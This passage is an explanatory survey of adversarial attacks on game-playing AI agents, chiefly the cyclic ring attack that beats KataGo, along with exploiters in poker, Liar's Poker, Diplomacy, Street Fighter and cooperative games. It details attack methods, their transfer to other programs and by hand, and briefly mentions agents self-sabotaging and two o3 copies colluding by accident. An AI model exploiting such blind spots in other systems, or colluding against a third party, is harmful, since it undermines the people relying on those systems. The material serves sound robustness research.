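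Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the problem inside the network. They made pairs of nearly identical positions, changing or moving a stone or two to break the ring in one of them without affecting the best move or the safety of any group. They then compared the network's activity on the two boards. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board.

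The same channels stood out in each of the three pairs, though more faintly in the pair where the ring was safe. They didn't stand out in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the researchers swapped an unrelated stone. These channels also changed most when KataGo's developers later trained it on positions with rings. They clearly respond to rings, but the mistake may begin earlier in the network, since the later training also noticeably changed activity from about layer 21 onward. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, and it comes from a few positions.

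### Why more search helps only partly

Search can correct an initial evaluation error by looking further ahead. But most branches of the tree stop long before the end of the game, and the search uses the value head to evaluate the positions where they stop. If the value head rates the ring as safe in every position before the capture, the search has to reach the capture itself to find the danger. To do that, it has to explore the moves that lead there, and the policy head partly determines which moves it explores.

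To measure how much search KataGo needs to find a winning move, Pelrine took ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of these positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. The extra search improved its choices and required a feasible amount of computation.

The adversary partly made up for KataGo's larger search by setting deeper traps. In 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 wins by an earlier adversary against 1,600 visits. A search that considered ten options at each move would have to examine a hundred times as many sequences to see two moves further. KataGo's search is more selective, but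 it still has to examine many more sequences.

The researchers then took five games that KataGo had lost with one million visits and gave it a billion visits at the last position in each game where it could still win. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is roughly a hundred times as many as programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

The falling win rates may overstate how much search protects KataGo. The adversary usually planned as though KataGo didn't search, so some of the drop may be due to worse predictions of KataGo's moves. An earlier version of the adversary lost some games to a searching KataGo when it planned this way, but won every test game when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. Exact simulation takes too much computation at high visit counts. But in five positions where the adversary had made a mistake that lost a won game against KataGo with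 one million visits, simulating just 100 of those visits corrected three of the mistakes.

The adversary did best when it used between 128 and 600 visits to search for its own moves. More search didn't help and may have made it slightly worse.

### A novice against the adversaries

Tony Wang, the study's first author, was the novice who beat both adversaries. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he beat the cyclic-adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and the pass-adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points.

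These were only four games, and the adversaries planned as if Wang were KataGo. The researchers doubt that this assumption mattered much, because the adversaries also do much worse against other versions of KataGo. The pass-adversary once beat an older KataGo network more than 90% of the time. As it trained further against the final network, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%.

The cyclic-adversary also did poorly against a very early, weak snapshot of KataGo. Pelrine's analysis of its games from the middle of training suggests why. The weak snapshot often defended its groups without obvious need when it was far ahead. It showed no sign of noticing the trap, but its cautious moves often happened to spoil it. Pelrine compares this to human beginners, who defend too much because they can't tell when a group is in danger. A novice may therefore avoid the trap partly because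 it is weak. The final KataGo is better at judging when it can safely leave a group alone, which usually makes it stronger, but it loses games when it misjudges one.

### The objection about the scoring rule

Wang and colleagues first published only the pass-adversary, and many Go players were unimpressed. In the forum discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several pointed out that KataGo would have won those games under the rules people use. Human players agree on which stones are dead before counting the score, and they play on if they disagree. The adversary's scattered stones are obviously dead, so by human standards KataGo was right to pass. One commenter congratulated KataGo on playing the way its users would want.

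The researchers replied that KataGo had trained under these computer rules. Its training varied the rules from game to game, and the network receives the current rules as input. Wu estimated that the rules used in the experiments, or ones very close to them, made up between a few per cent and 20% of KataGo's training data, and no other set of rules was more common. KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass more readily against people, but the researchers had turned them off.

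KataGo's training rules don't require a player to capture dead stones inside fully secured territory, and some critics thought this created a mismatch. The exception doesn't apply to the games in question, because KataGo hadn't fully secured its territory, and one of the critics withdrew the objection after checking this. KataGo also stops passing in these positions with a little search, which would make no sense if passing were the right move under the rules it was following.

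The pass trick exposes a real mistake by KataGo's network, but it has little practical importance because hardly anyone runs KataGo without search. One commenter argued that the policy head is only meant to suggest moves for the search to check, and that training it to handle such rare positions might make it weaker elsewhere. In the cyclic attack, the adversary captures a large group in the ordinary way, so the attack doesn't depend on the scoring rule or on a lack of search.

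### The objection about cost

The cyclic-adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, or 14% of KataGo's training computation. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* thought it misleading to say that people had beaten KataGo, because a program had found the winning strategy using that much computation. The commenter added that if someone could query a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and train against it, it would be debatable whether that person had really beaten Carlsen. Another replied that chess players already use computers to prepare for particular opponents, and doubted that Carlsen had any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit this way.

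The attack used a lot of compute in absolute terms. An early version of KataGo needed only 513 GPU-days of training to beat ELF OpenGo, so the compute used for the cyclic-adversary could have trained a superhuman Go program about four times over. The adversary played only at a novice's level because it had trained for a different goal.

Wang and colleagues show that a weaker version of the attack needs much less computation. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's training computation, the adversary was winning 65% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6%, it was winning 94%. Much of the remaining computation went to running KataGo's search during training. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of the number KataGo played, but towards the end KataGo was using up to 131,072 visits per move. The 14% figure is probably too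 high, because the researchers used a minimum estimate of KataGo's training computation.

An attacker has to train the adversary only once. The adversary can then play any number of games with a small network and 600 visits per move, and people can copy its attack by hand.

### The objection that every imperfect player has a weakness

Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so KataGo was bound to have some weakness, and some researchers found the result unsurprising. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* quotes a critic on Twitter who wrote that textbooks already explain why simple self-play can produce exploitable policies, and that researchers had studied better methods for decades. Wang and colleagues replied that most of the machine-learning experts they had spoken to beforehand expected the attack to fail. They also argued that self-play is so widely used that its limits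 should be common knowledge.

KataGo loses to a general strategy that works from many different positions, even though a beginner can defend against it. Theory predicts that KataGo has some weakness, but that weakness could have been a single sequence of 200 exact moves that no training run would ever find.

Go programs had other flaws. Many misjudge ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome depends on stones far away. They also mishandle a few very complicated openings. Because these flaws were already known, Wu had been able to address them in KataGo by adding a hand-written ladder calculation to the network's input and a large collection of opening variations to its training. Programmers also knew that rings could confuse Go programs, but nobody knew that an opponent could create one in almost every game and win with it.

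## Attacks by transfer and by human players

The adversaries that beat KataGo played about a million training games against copies of it. An attacker who can't get a copy of the victim can still train against a different program and hope the attack carries over, or learn the attack from game records and play it by hand. How well these substitutes work gives some idea of how much having a copy helps an attacker.

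### From KataGo to other programs

Wang and colleagues ran their cyclic-adversary, which wins by capturing a ring of stones, against two Go programs it had never played. Leela Zero examined up to 40,000 positions per move and ELF OpenGo up to 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, so they play better than any human. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the difference in win rates could easily be due to chance.

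These are poor results for an attack that won 97% of its games against KataGo, but they are far too good for a player this weak. In the Elo rating system, a player rated $d$ points below an opponent should win a share

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

of their games, so a 3.5% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 576 points. In the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers applied this to the top-rated human, who had 3,828 points. Someone who won 3.5% of games against that player would have a rating of about 3,250, enough for a place in the world's top 250. Anyone who could do the same against ELF OpenGo by ordinary means would have to be at least a strong professional. The adversary loses to a novice, so its wins must come from a flaw in its opponents. The games themselves confirm this, because the adversary won them by capturing rings.

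The win rates may have been low because the adversary planned its moves as if it were still playing KataGo, while Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo often replied differently. The researchers weren't sure that a correct model of the opponent would have helped. David Wu, KataGo's creator, entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and found that all three badly misjudged rings, just as KataGo did. He suggested that some programs may happen to prefer moves that make a ring harder to form, but that the main reason was probably the adversary's lack of training against them.

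A later experiment supports Wu's view. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues ran the original adversary against their vision-transformer program, and it won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, an adversary won 78% of games, even though the transformer used 65,536 visits. The program already had the flaw, but the attacker needed a copy of the program to exploit it reliably.

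### Between versions of one program

An attack can also fail to carry over from one version of a program to another. At the start of its training, the cyclic-adversary beat only a very early KataGo network. By the time it could beat the final network, it also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but poorly against the very early one.

Wang and colleagues also trained separate adversaries against the quarter-trained and final networks. Each did better against the network it had trained on, whatever the amount of search, so the adversary trained on the final network won less often against the quarter-trained network, even though that network is the weaker player. Later, the researchers retrained the cyclic-adversary to beat a version of KataGo that had learned to resist it. Its win rate against the original network then fell from 97% to 56%. Replacing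 a network may therefore weaken an existing attack without fixing the flaw behind it.

Some attacks transfer much better than others. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against their hardened version of KataGo, then tried it on the official KataGo network from December 2023. It won 66% of games when that network used 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. An adversary trained against the official network won only 5% of games against their version. Another adversary tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, which a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This adversary won no games against the original KataGo or the transformer, even when they used only four visits.

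### A human learns the attack

People can transfer the attack to other agents better than the program that discovered it. Wang and colleagues' Go expert, Pelrine, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. According to the forum discussion, he plays at about 6 dan amateur level, comparable to an international master in chess, so he is very strong but not a professional.

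The best-known result is Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games, reported in the press in February 2023. His opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the public server KGS, where it was the strongest bot available at the time. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*, which follows a Financial Times report, gives the opponent only as KataGo. According to *Human games*, Pelrine captured a ring in the lost game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

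Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start of the game. A human professional with nine handicap stones would win almost every game against any opponent.

Pelrine then beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. The KataGo network was newer than the one the adversary had trained against and at least as strong. At 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games against Leela Zero, while the adversary had won 6% of its games against it at up to 40,000 visits. The settings differ and nine games is a small sample, but the gap is large. Pelrine knew what the trap was for, so he could adapt when a program answered unexpectedly. He is also a far better Go player than the adversary and needed to give away less of the board while preparing the trap.

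In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had a small group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the board so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring around that group. His own stones surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo still had time to save the ring but didn't, and resigned at move 210. The attack can work even when the attacker makes mistakes. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had so many gaps that the bot could easily have saved its stones.

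### Copying attacks on hardened programs

KataGo's developers later trained it on ring positions, and Tseng and colleagues found new adversaries that beat the hardened versions. Pelrine tried to copy these attacks by hand too, with mixed results:

- The two-stone trick worked against the December 2023 network when it played without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed, although the trained adversary won 91% of its games at 512.
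- One new form of the ring attack took more than 20 attempts to work against the same network at 512 visits.
- Another form, which uses a larger ring, worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.
- The ring attack on the transformer was the easiest of all, even at 65,536 visits.

The two-stone trick is hard for a person to copy because KataGo has to search enough to rate the losing move highly, but not enough to work out what follows. That balance depends on how KataGo divides its search over the whole board, which the adversary can probably control more precisely than a person can. A large ring is a much simpler goal for a person.

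Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to make the ring attack work, and finally succeeded by adding a threat elsewhere on the board, a tactic the trained adversary doesn't use. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the adversary may instead exploit subtle blind spots, which are much easier to find with gray-box access than by watching games. If so, people can learn the general plan of an attack from game records, but not its fine details.

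Those 20 attempts also show why a published win means little without the number of failures. Wang and colleagues list successful human attacks on ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, and Tseng and colleagues add Golaxy, but neither paper reports how often the players lost. Players choose which games to report, and they either choose the opponent's settings or face a server bot whose settings are unpublished. These reports show that the attack can work against a program, but not how often.

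The wins against FineArt and Golaxy are informative because both programs are closed-source. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn an attack on an open program and use it against a closed one. These wins suggest that people have already done so, and that keeping a program private offers limited protection if a similar one is public.

### Why years of play did not reveal the flaw

KataGo was in public use for about three years without anyone being known to have exploited its trouble with rings of stones. Once the adversary's game records were available, people repeated the attack against several programs, so it was evidently much harder to find than to copy.

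Players had little chance to notice the weakness in ordinary games. Wu told the forum that a large ring in real danger comes up only every few years in top professional play, and is usually news in the Go world. To create one on purpose, a player has to give the program a large part of the board. If the trap fails, the player loses heavily, with no sign that the idea was nearly right. Most people were also using KataGo to study or practise, so they had little reason to try hundreds of bad-looking games.

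Human play reveals weaknesses that arise in normal games. KataGo learned several complicated openings, including the Flying Dagger, from added examples. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without those examples. Ryan Li, a professional, played the Flying Dagger against the transformer, gained a large early advantage and won. The researchers asked Li to avoid the opening in the next game, and the transformer won.

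Someone may have beaten KataGo with a ring before 2022 and thought it was luck, or never mentioned it. Even so, a long period of public use without a known exploit is weak evidence that a program would withstand a deliberate search for one, because its users may never have played the kind of game in which the flaw matters.

### OpenAI Five in public

At the Arena, OpenAI Five's public event in April 2019, human players were trying to beat the agent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams took part and that 29 of them won a total of 42 games.

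OpenAI Five's published win rate of 99.4% somewhat overstates its strength. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games they lost, many probably because they were already behind. If we leave these out, OpenAI Five lost 42 of 4,117 games, or about 1%. It was still hard to beat. GamesBeat reported that the first human win came after 459 games, and that teams with at least one win lost about three quarters of their games.

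One team's ten wins came in a row. If the team had an independent 1% chance of winning each game, the probability of ten straight wins would be one in $10^{20}$, so luck cannot explain the streak. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team consistently used split-pushing, attacking several parts of the map at once to stretch the defence. This is the best evidence from the Arena of a repeatable weakness. But good teams ordinarily use split-pushing against each other, and nobody tested whether a weak team could win with it.

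The remaining 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so nearly all of them won only once. Engadget wrote that three other teams won three games in a row, but by Berner and colleagues' totals, at most two could have done so.

OpenAI's earlier one-against-one bot had done worse in this respect. *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three types of method that tournament visitors used to beat it over more than 1,000 games. In the first, a clear exploit, players got dozens of the bot's computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell. The second was to buy two items that made the player faster than the bot early on. The third was to land several difficult attacks at the start, which took great skill and may have been good play rather than an exploit.

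The Arena results therefore suggest that OpenAI Five had fewer easy weaknesses than the earlier bot, but the event was a small test compared with a trained attack. The public played less than 1% as many games as the cyclic adversary played in training. Teams had only black-box access, and few had time to learn from each other's wins. OpenAI's training run continued until the day after the Arena closed, so the agent may have changed during the event, which would have made a trick harder to repeat. ONE Esports mentions allegations of cheating by human players, which are difficult to check at a public event.

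### Attacking an imitation of the victim

An attacker who can only watch a victim might train a network to imitate it, then use the imitation to plan an attack. Bui and colleagues developed a version of this for the simulated robot games. The imitation predicts what the victim would do in situations the adversary's own games never reached.

Their method trains three networks together. The adversary plays the victim, which produces a record of the victim's behaviour. A discriminator learns to tell the victim's actions from those of an imitator, and the imitator learns to fool it. The adversary then trains on both its real games and the imitator's predictions. At each step, the imitator's reward is

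$$\log D(s, a_\nu) - r_\alpha(s)$$

where $D(s, a_\nu)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that action $a_\nu$ in state $s$ came from the real victim, and $r_\alpha$ is the adversary's reward. The first term rewards the imitator for acting like the victim. The second rewards it for making the adversary do badly, so the imitator becomes a somewhat stronger version of the victim. Bui and colleagues added this term partly because there are too few examples of the victim's behaviour early in training for a good copy.

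The adversary's learning complicates the imitation. Each time the adversary changes its play, the victim faces different situations, and the imitator has to learn from those. Bui and colleagues prove that small changes in the adversary's policy change the victim's average reward only slightly, so the imitator's task should become stable once the adversary's policy does. In all four robot games, their adversaries won or drew more often than those trained with earlier methods.

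However, the adversary keeps playing the real victim throughout training, as it does in the earlier method by Wu and colleagues, where an imitation of the victim's network worked about as well as the real one. Both results suggest that an attacker who can play the victim often enough doesn't need to query its network directly, but they don't show what an attacker could do with only a fixed collection of games.

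An attacker could probably learn little from such a collection about how the victim handles the positions the attack depends on. Records of KataGo's ordinary games, for example, contain very few endangered rings. A better option in Go is to train against a similar program that is publicly available. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudge rings as KataGo does, although none of them learned by imitating it.

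## Trained exploiters in other games and in teams

Most of the detailed evidence about adversarial policies comes from robots and Go programs, but researchers now train opponents against frozen agents in many other games. They usually do this to measure exploitability, and call the trained opponent an exploiter. As with any adversary, the exploiter's winnings give only a lower bound on how much the agent can lose, and they don't show whether the exploiter found a trick or became the better player.

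### Another Go program

Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against two Go agents built to the AlphaZero design. One agent's value network learned to predict the final result of the game, as in the original design, and the other's was modified to predict the agent's own estimate 25 moves later. The modified agent was stronger, winning about 77% of the games between them, but it was also easier to exploit. When the agents used 800 visits per move, the exploiter won about 40% of games against the modified agent and 20% against the original.

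Those exploiters faced 800 visits from the start of their training. Timbers and colleagues then trained an exploiter in stages, against an agent using 1 visit, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. They report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the same experiment, give 90% against the agent without search and 65% against the agent at 800 visits. Even at 65%, changing only the exploiter's training schedule was enough to make an agent that had looked fairly safe lose most of its games.

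Wang and colleagues estimate that the victim at 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. An exploiter would have to be stronger still to beat it through ordinary play. Timbers and colleagues used 100,000 learning steps instead of the standard 800,000, so it seems more likely that the exploiter found a specific flaw in the victim. The win rates can't confirm this, but games between the exploiter and weaker players, like those a novice played against KataGo's adversaries, would settle the question.

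### Poker

An exploiter in poker can't see the victim's cards, but gray-box access lets it calculate how likely each hand is. For every hand $h$ that the victim might hold, the exploiter queries the victim's policy for the probability of each action $a_i$ the victim has taken so far:

$$\Pr(h \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \;\propto\; \Pr(h) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi_\nu(a_i \mid h)$$

Suppose the victim has a strong hand 20% of the time, and raises with 90% of its strong hands and 10% of its weak ones. After a raise, the chance that it has a strong hand is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. An opponent with only black-box access would have to play many hands to learn the two raising rates.

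Lisý and Bowling's local best response, a poker method from 2017, relies on this calculation. Timbers and colleagues replaced its rule of thumb with a trained network and a deeper search. They then compared their exploiter's results against Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit hold'em, with those Lisý and Bowling had published. The table gives the exploiters' winnings in big blinds per hand.

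| Exploiter | Actions available | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Local best response | Fold or call | 0.52 |
| Local best response | 56 bet sizes | 0.76 |
| Local best response, only checking or calling in the first two rounds | 56 bet sizes | 3.76 |
| Local best response, only checking or calling in the first two rounds | Fold, call, bet the pot, go all in | 4.02 |
| Trained exploiter | Fold, call, bet the pot, go all in | 1.26 |

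Slumbot lost more than five times as much to the most successful exploiter as it would have lost by folding every hand, which loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand.

With 56 bet sizes, local best response won about five times as much from Slumbot when it had to stay passive in the first two rounds as when it was unrestricted. A true best response can't gain by giving up options, so the unrestricted version must have been choosing badly in those rounds. Testing with only that version would have made Slumbot look much safer than it was. The trained exploiter's winnings were also less than a third of Slumbot's largest known loss, although it played a reconstruction of Slumbot that may differ from the original.

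The exploiter that won 0.52 a hand played oddly by ordinary standards. It never bet or raised, so it could win only the blinds and any money Slumbot added. This passive play works because the exploiter has access to Slumbot's action probabilities for each hand. It would probably win much less against an opponent without that information.

An exploiter that does well against simple bots can still fall far short against a strong program. In the 2022 version of the study, Timbers and colleagues' trained exploiter won 97% of what a best response would at limit hold'em against a bot that always calls, and 90% against a bot that acts at random.

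### Liar's Poker, Liar's Dice and Stratego

In Liar's Poker, each player has a private hand of digits. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, and the round ends when everyone else challenges a bid. *Beyond Reasoning* describes Solly, an agent that plays small versions of the game about as well as former Wall Street traders known for their skill at it.

To measure Solly's exploitability, *Beyond Reasoning* trained a small network for a million steps against frozen copies of Solly from different stages of its training. In the three-player game, each seat had its own exploiter, which played against two copies of Solly. A player who won every round with a successful bid would average 2 units. The exploiters averaged about 1.0 against a Solly with 10,000 steps of training and about 0.25 against much later versions. An exploiter network with layers four times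 as large did no better.

In the two-player game, the exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands against the finished Solly, a profit of 12 units per 100 hands with a standard error of 3. Elite human players made 4 units per 100 hands, but they played only 100 hands and the standard error was 10, so their long-run average could be as high as the exploiter's or could be a loss.

The exploiter probably wasn't a strong player in general. It always chose the same action in the same situation, and in a bluffing game this lets a careful opponent infer its hand from its bids. Solly never adapts, so being predictable didn't hurt the exploiter in their games. Nobody tested whether a weak player could beat the exploiter.

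Developers of new training methods use exploiters to compare their agents with others. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their method with four alternatives. In small games they calculated exploitability exactly. In Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit hold'em, they trained a new exploiter against each policy for 10,000 updates, about 4% of the 250,000 in a full training run. When they also had the NashPG policies play the others directly, NashPG had a positive average score against all four, though its lead over the closest rival was within the noise in Liar's Dice and Battleship.

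The methods ranked in roughly the same order against the exploiters as in the direct matches, and Yu and colleagues take this as some evidence that the exploiters' results are informative. The same order could also arise if the exploiters had only learned to play the game reasonably well, since they would still do best against the weakest policies. In the Go experiment, by contrast, the agent that won the direct match was the one that lost more to its exploiter.

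The evidence for Stratego is less direct. DeepNash was trained to approach an equilibrium strategy, which would be hard to exploit. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. Those programs had not trained against DeepNash, so their losses are little evidence of what an exploiter could do. KataGo would also beat nearly all existing Go programs, yet trained exploiters have beaten it. Solly was trained with a version of DeepNash's method on a far smaller game, and an exploiter could still make a steady profit from it.

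### Video games

A trained exploiter can do worse than it would by copying its victim. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) trained exploiters against agents for six two-player Atari games, and some of the resulting exploitability estimates were negative. True exploitability can't be negative in a symmetric zero-sum game, because an exploiter could break even on average by playing the victim's own policy. A negative estimate therefore means that the exploiter's training failed. The paper describes one agent for a boxing game as non-exploitable, but the tests show only that this type of exploiter didn't beat it.

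Exploiters did much better in Street Fighter, a one-on-one fighting game. Zihan Ding's 2026 Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, tests agents from six training methods. For each agent, Ding trained an exploiter with PPO until it stopped improving. The exploiters won between 88% and 100% of their fights.

Of the two-player methods, plain self-play, in which two agents learn simultaneously, used the fewest training steps, about 46 million. League training, which keeps a large population of agents, including some that train to beat the others, used the most, about 14 times as many. Its agents were much stronger, rated 600 Elo points higher on the left side of the screen and 339 higher on the right. Yet exploiters won 94% of fights against the league agents on both sides, compared with 96% on the left and 91% on the right against the self-play agents. Win rates this high leave little room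 to detect a difference between the methods, but the league agents were evidently still far from unexploitable despite their greater ordinary strength.

Human players also tried to exploit the agents and won fairly consistently with simple but not bizarre tactics, blocking and landing low kicks at the right moments. The agents weren't superhuman. The game's built-in computer opponent could defeat most of them, so the trained exploiters may have won partly by being better fighters.

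Published exploiter results can overstate or understate how exploitable agents are. Researchers are less likely to publish attacks that fail, and those presenting a new training method have little reason to search for a stronger exploiter once their agent looks safe. Because exploiters differ in budget, access and design, and researchers differ in their aims, comparing win rates across games doesn't show which games produce the most exploitable agents.

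### More than two players

In games with more than two players, low exploitability can be a sign of bad play. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form alliances and fight for control of Europe. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents by placing one exploiter among six copies of the same frozen network, and warned that the copies could follow a fixed script and unite against any player who departs from it. The exploiter would then win very little, even though the copies might play terribly with other players.

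In the same study, two of the reinforcement-learning methods produced agents that were less exploitable than a network trained by imitation, as measured by an exploiter that chose its actions using only a few samples of the victims' play. The advantage was no longer clear when the researchers used the best exploiter they had found for each agent.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) tried two kinds of exploiter in a two-player version of the game. One treated the victim as a black box and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. The other started from the victim's own networks and trained them further to find a best response instead of an equilibrium. The second method requires white-box access, so it suits a developer testing an agent before release. It also means the exploiter doesn't have to learn the game from scratch, which the chess attackers described earlier failed to do.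 But an exploiter that begins as a copy of the victim may share its blind spots, and Wang and colleagues chose random starting weights partly to avoid this.

### Partners who fail on purpose

In the games covered so far, the exploiter gains whatever the victim loses. In a cooperative game both players receive the same reward, so an attacker can lower the victim's score by lowering its own, for example by refusing to do its share of the work or getting in its partner's way.

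Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They observed it in Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for delivering dishes. Some training methods try to produce varied agents by rewarding them for doing well with their own partner and badly with other agents. With one such method, agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. When paired with a stranger, the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish. They hadn't found different ways of cooking.

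A developer learns nothing useful about the victim from sabotage, because no policy could do well with a partner that sabotages it. In a small game much like one that Lauffer and colleagues use, two people carry a table towards a pair of doors. They earn 1 point each if they choose the same door and nothing if they choose different doors. The person at the back can also drop the table, in which case they each lose a point.

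| | Back: left door | Back: right door | Back: drop the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front: left door | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Front: right door | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the victim is at the front and always goes left. An adversary whose only goal is to minimise the victim's score drops the table. The victim gets −1, but going right would also have got it −1, so the attack hasn't exposed a mistake.

### Adversaries that some partner would want

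Lauffer and colleagues rule out sabotage by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that its partner might have played. With $U$ for the players' shared score, the adversary's problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} U(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_\nu) \ \text{for some } \pi'_\nu$$

Dropping the table is never a best response, so the adversary isn't allowed to do it. Going right is the best response to a partner who goes right, so the adversary goes right and the victim scores 0. This does expose a weakness, because a victim that chose each door half the time would average 0.5 with any partner that met the requirement. In a zero-sum game, the requirement doesn't restrict the adversary's strongest attack, since the best response to the victim is already the policy that hurts it most.

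Training a neural network under this constraint is difficult because nobody can list all the partners to which a policy might be a best response. Lauffer and colleagues' method, Rational Policy Gradient, adds an agent called a manipulator. The adversary trains with the manipulator as its partner and is trained only to earn as many points as possible. The manipulator is trained to play in ways that teach the adversary habits that work badly with the victim.

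To do this, the manipulator has to predict how its own behaviour will affect the adversary's learning. Write $\theta_\alpha$, $\theta_M$ and $\theta_\nu$ for the weights of the adversary, the manipulator and the victim. Leaving out step sizes, one round of training first calculates where the adversary's weights would go next:

$$\theta'_\alpha = \theta_\alpha + \nabla_{\theta_\alpha} U(\theta_\alpha, \theta_M)$$

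It then changes the manipulator's weights in the direction that would make this updated adversary score worst with the victim:

$$\theta_M \leftarrow \theta_M - \nabla_{\theta_M} U(\theta'_\alpha, \theta_\nu)$$

The manipulator's weights affect the victim's score only through $\theta'_\alpha$, so the manipulator can lower that score only by changing what the adversary learns. The adversary then takes its own learning step, and the researchers discard the manipulator when training ends.

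The manipulator could still keep the adversary away from situations that arise with the victim, so that the adversary would fail in them for lack of training. To prevent this, the adversary also trains to score well in some games with the victim itself, which are given a small weight.

In Overcooked, a victim trained by self-play scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 when paired with an adversary trained by the method. The victim had learned to rely on both cooks moving clockwise around a cramped kitchen. The adversary moved anticlockwise, so they met head-on and each waited for the other to give way.

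This exploit is much less odd than a blocker lying in a heap. Moving anticlockwise is as good a habit as moving clockwise, and a person might well have it. Unlike most people, though, the adversary doesn't step aside after a few seconds. The requirement allows this because the adversary only has to play well with some partner, not adapt sensibly to the one it has. The training also only approximates a best response, so the adversary's failure to step aside may be partly due to imperfect training.

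These attacks can also miss weaknesses, as happened in a game where players score by collecting coins of the same colour and can't see each other. An ordinary adversary cut every victim's score to zero by collecting nothing. A Rational Policy Gradient adversary lowered the score of one self-play victim only from 0.98, its score in training, to 0.96, which makes the victim look robust. But a variant that searched for partners with whom another agent did well and the victim did badly lowered the same victim's score to 0.16. The first Rational Policy Gradient adversary searched for the permitted partner that would lower the victim's score the most, so it should have done at least as much damage.

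### Attacks on teams

In a larger team, an attacker who controls one member can do harm just by making that member useless. Peng and colleagues, who used bystanders to disrupt driving agents, also ran a control in which one teammate acted at random, and that alone did a lot of damage. In the robot games, by contrast, a blocker that moved at random almost never beat the runner, because an opponent has to do something effective to win.

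The fair baseline for an attack on a team is the same team with one member acting at random. Suppose a team wins 90% of its games normally, 50% when one member acts at random and 40% when a trained attacker controls that member. Only 10 of the 50 percentage points lost under attack depend on what the attacker learned. Even those 10 may come from deliberate obstruction that no team could overcome.

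Players can also hurt a third party without having trained to do so. When Solly played three-handed Liar's Poker against two copies of OpenAI's o3 language model, it lost about 3 units per 100 rounds, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. *Beyond Reasoning* suggests that the copies colluded by accident. Each copy's bids closely reflected its hand, and the other could take advantage of this because it bid by the same rules. Entering two copies of one program in such a game might give a player an edge over a frozen agent that neither copy could get alone.

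### Bargaining with a fixed language model

Bargaining combines shared and opposed interests, since both sides lose if the talks fail but each wants the larger share. Suppose a frozen language model is negotiating over $100 and will accept any offer of at least $10. An agent trained against it with reinforcement learning will learn to offer $10. This is ordinary hard bargaining, and it would work on anyone with such a low limit. If the agent found a strange phrase that made the model accept $2, that would be an odd exploit. An experimenter could not distinguish the two from the amount won against the original model alone, but could do so by making the same offers in plain language and trying the agent's messages on other negotiators.

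Results from Liar's Poker suggest that an agent can beat a language model just by playing well. Solly had not trained against any language models, but it won 60% of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. The models calculated probabilities and mostly assumed that nobody was bluffing. GPT-4.1 never raised its own bid after a challenge, and 83% of Solly's wins against it came when GPT-4.1 wrongly challenged a bid. Solly won 19 units per 100 hands, more than the 12 that an exploiter trained specifically to beat Solly won against it.

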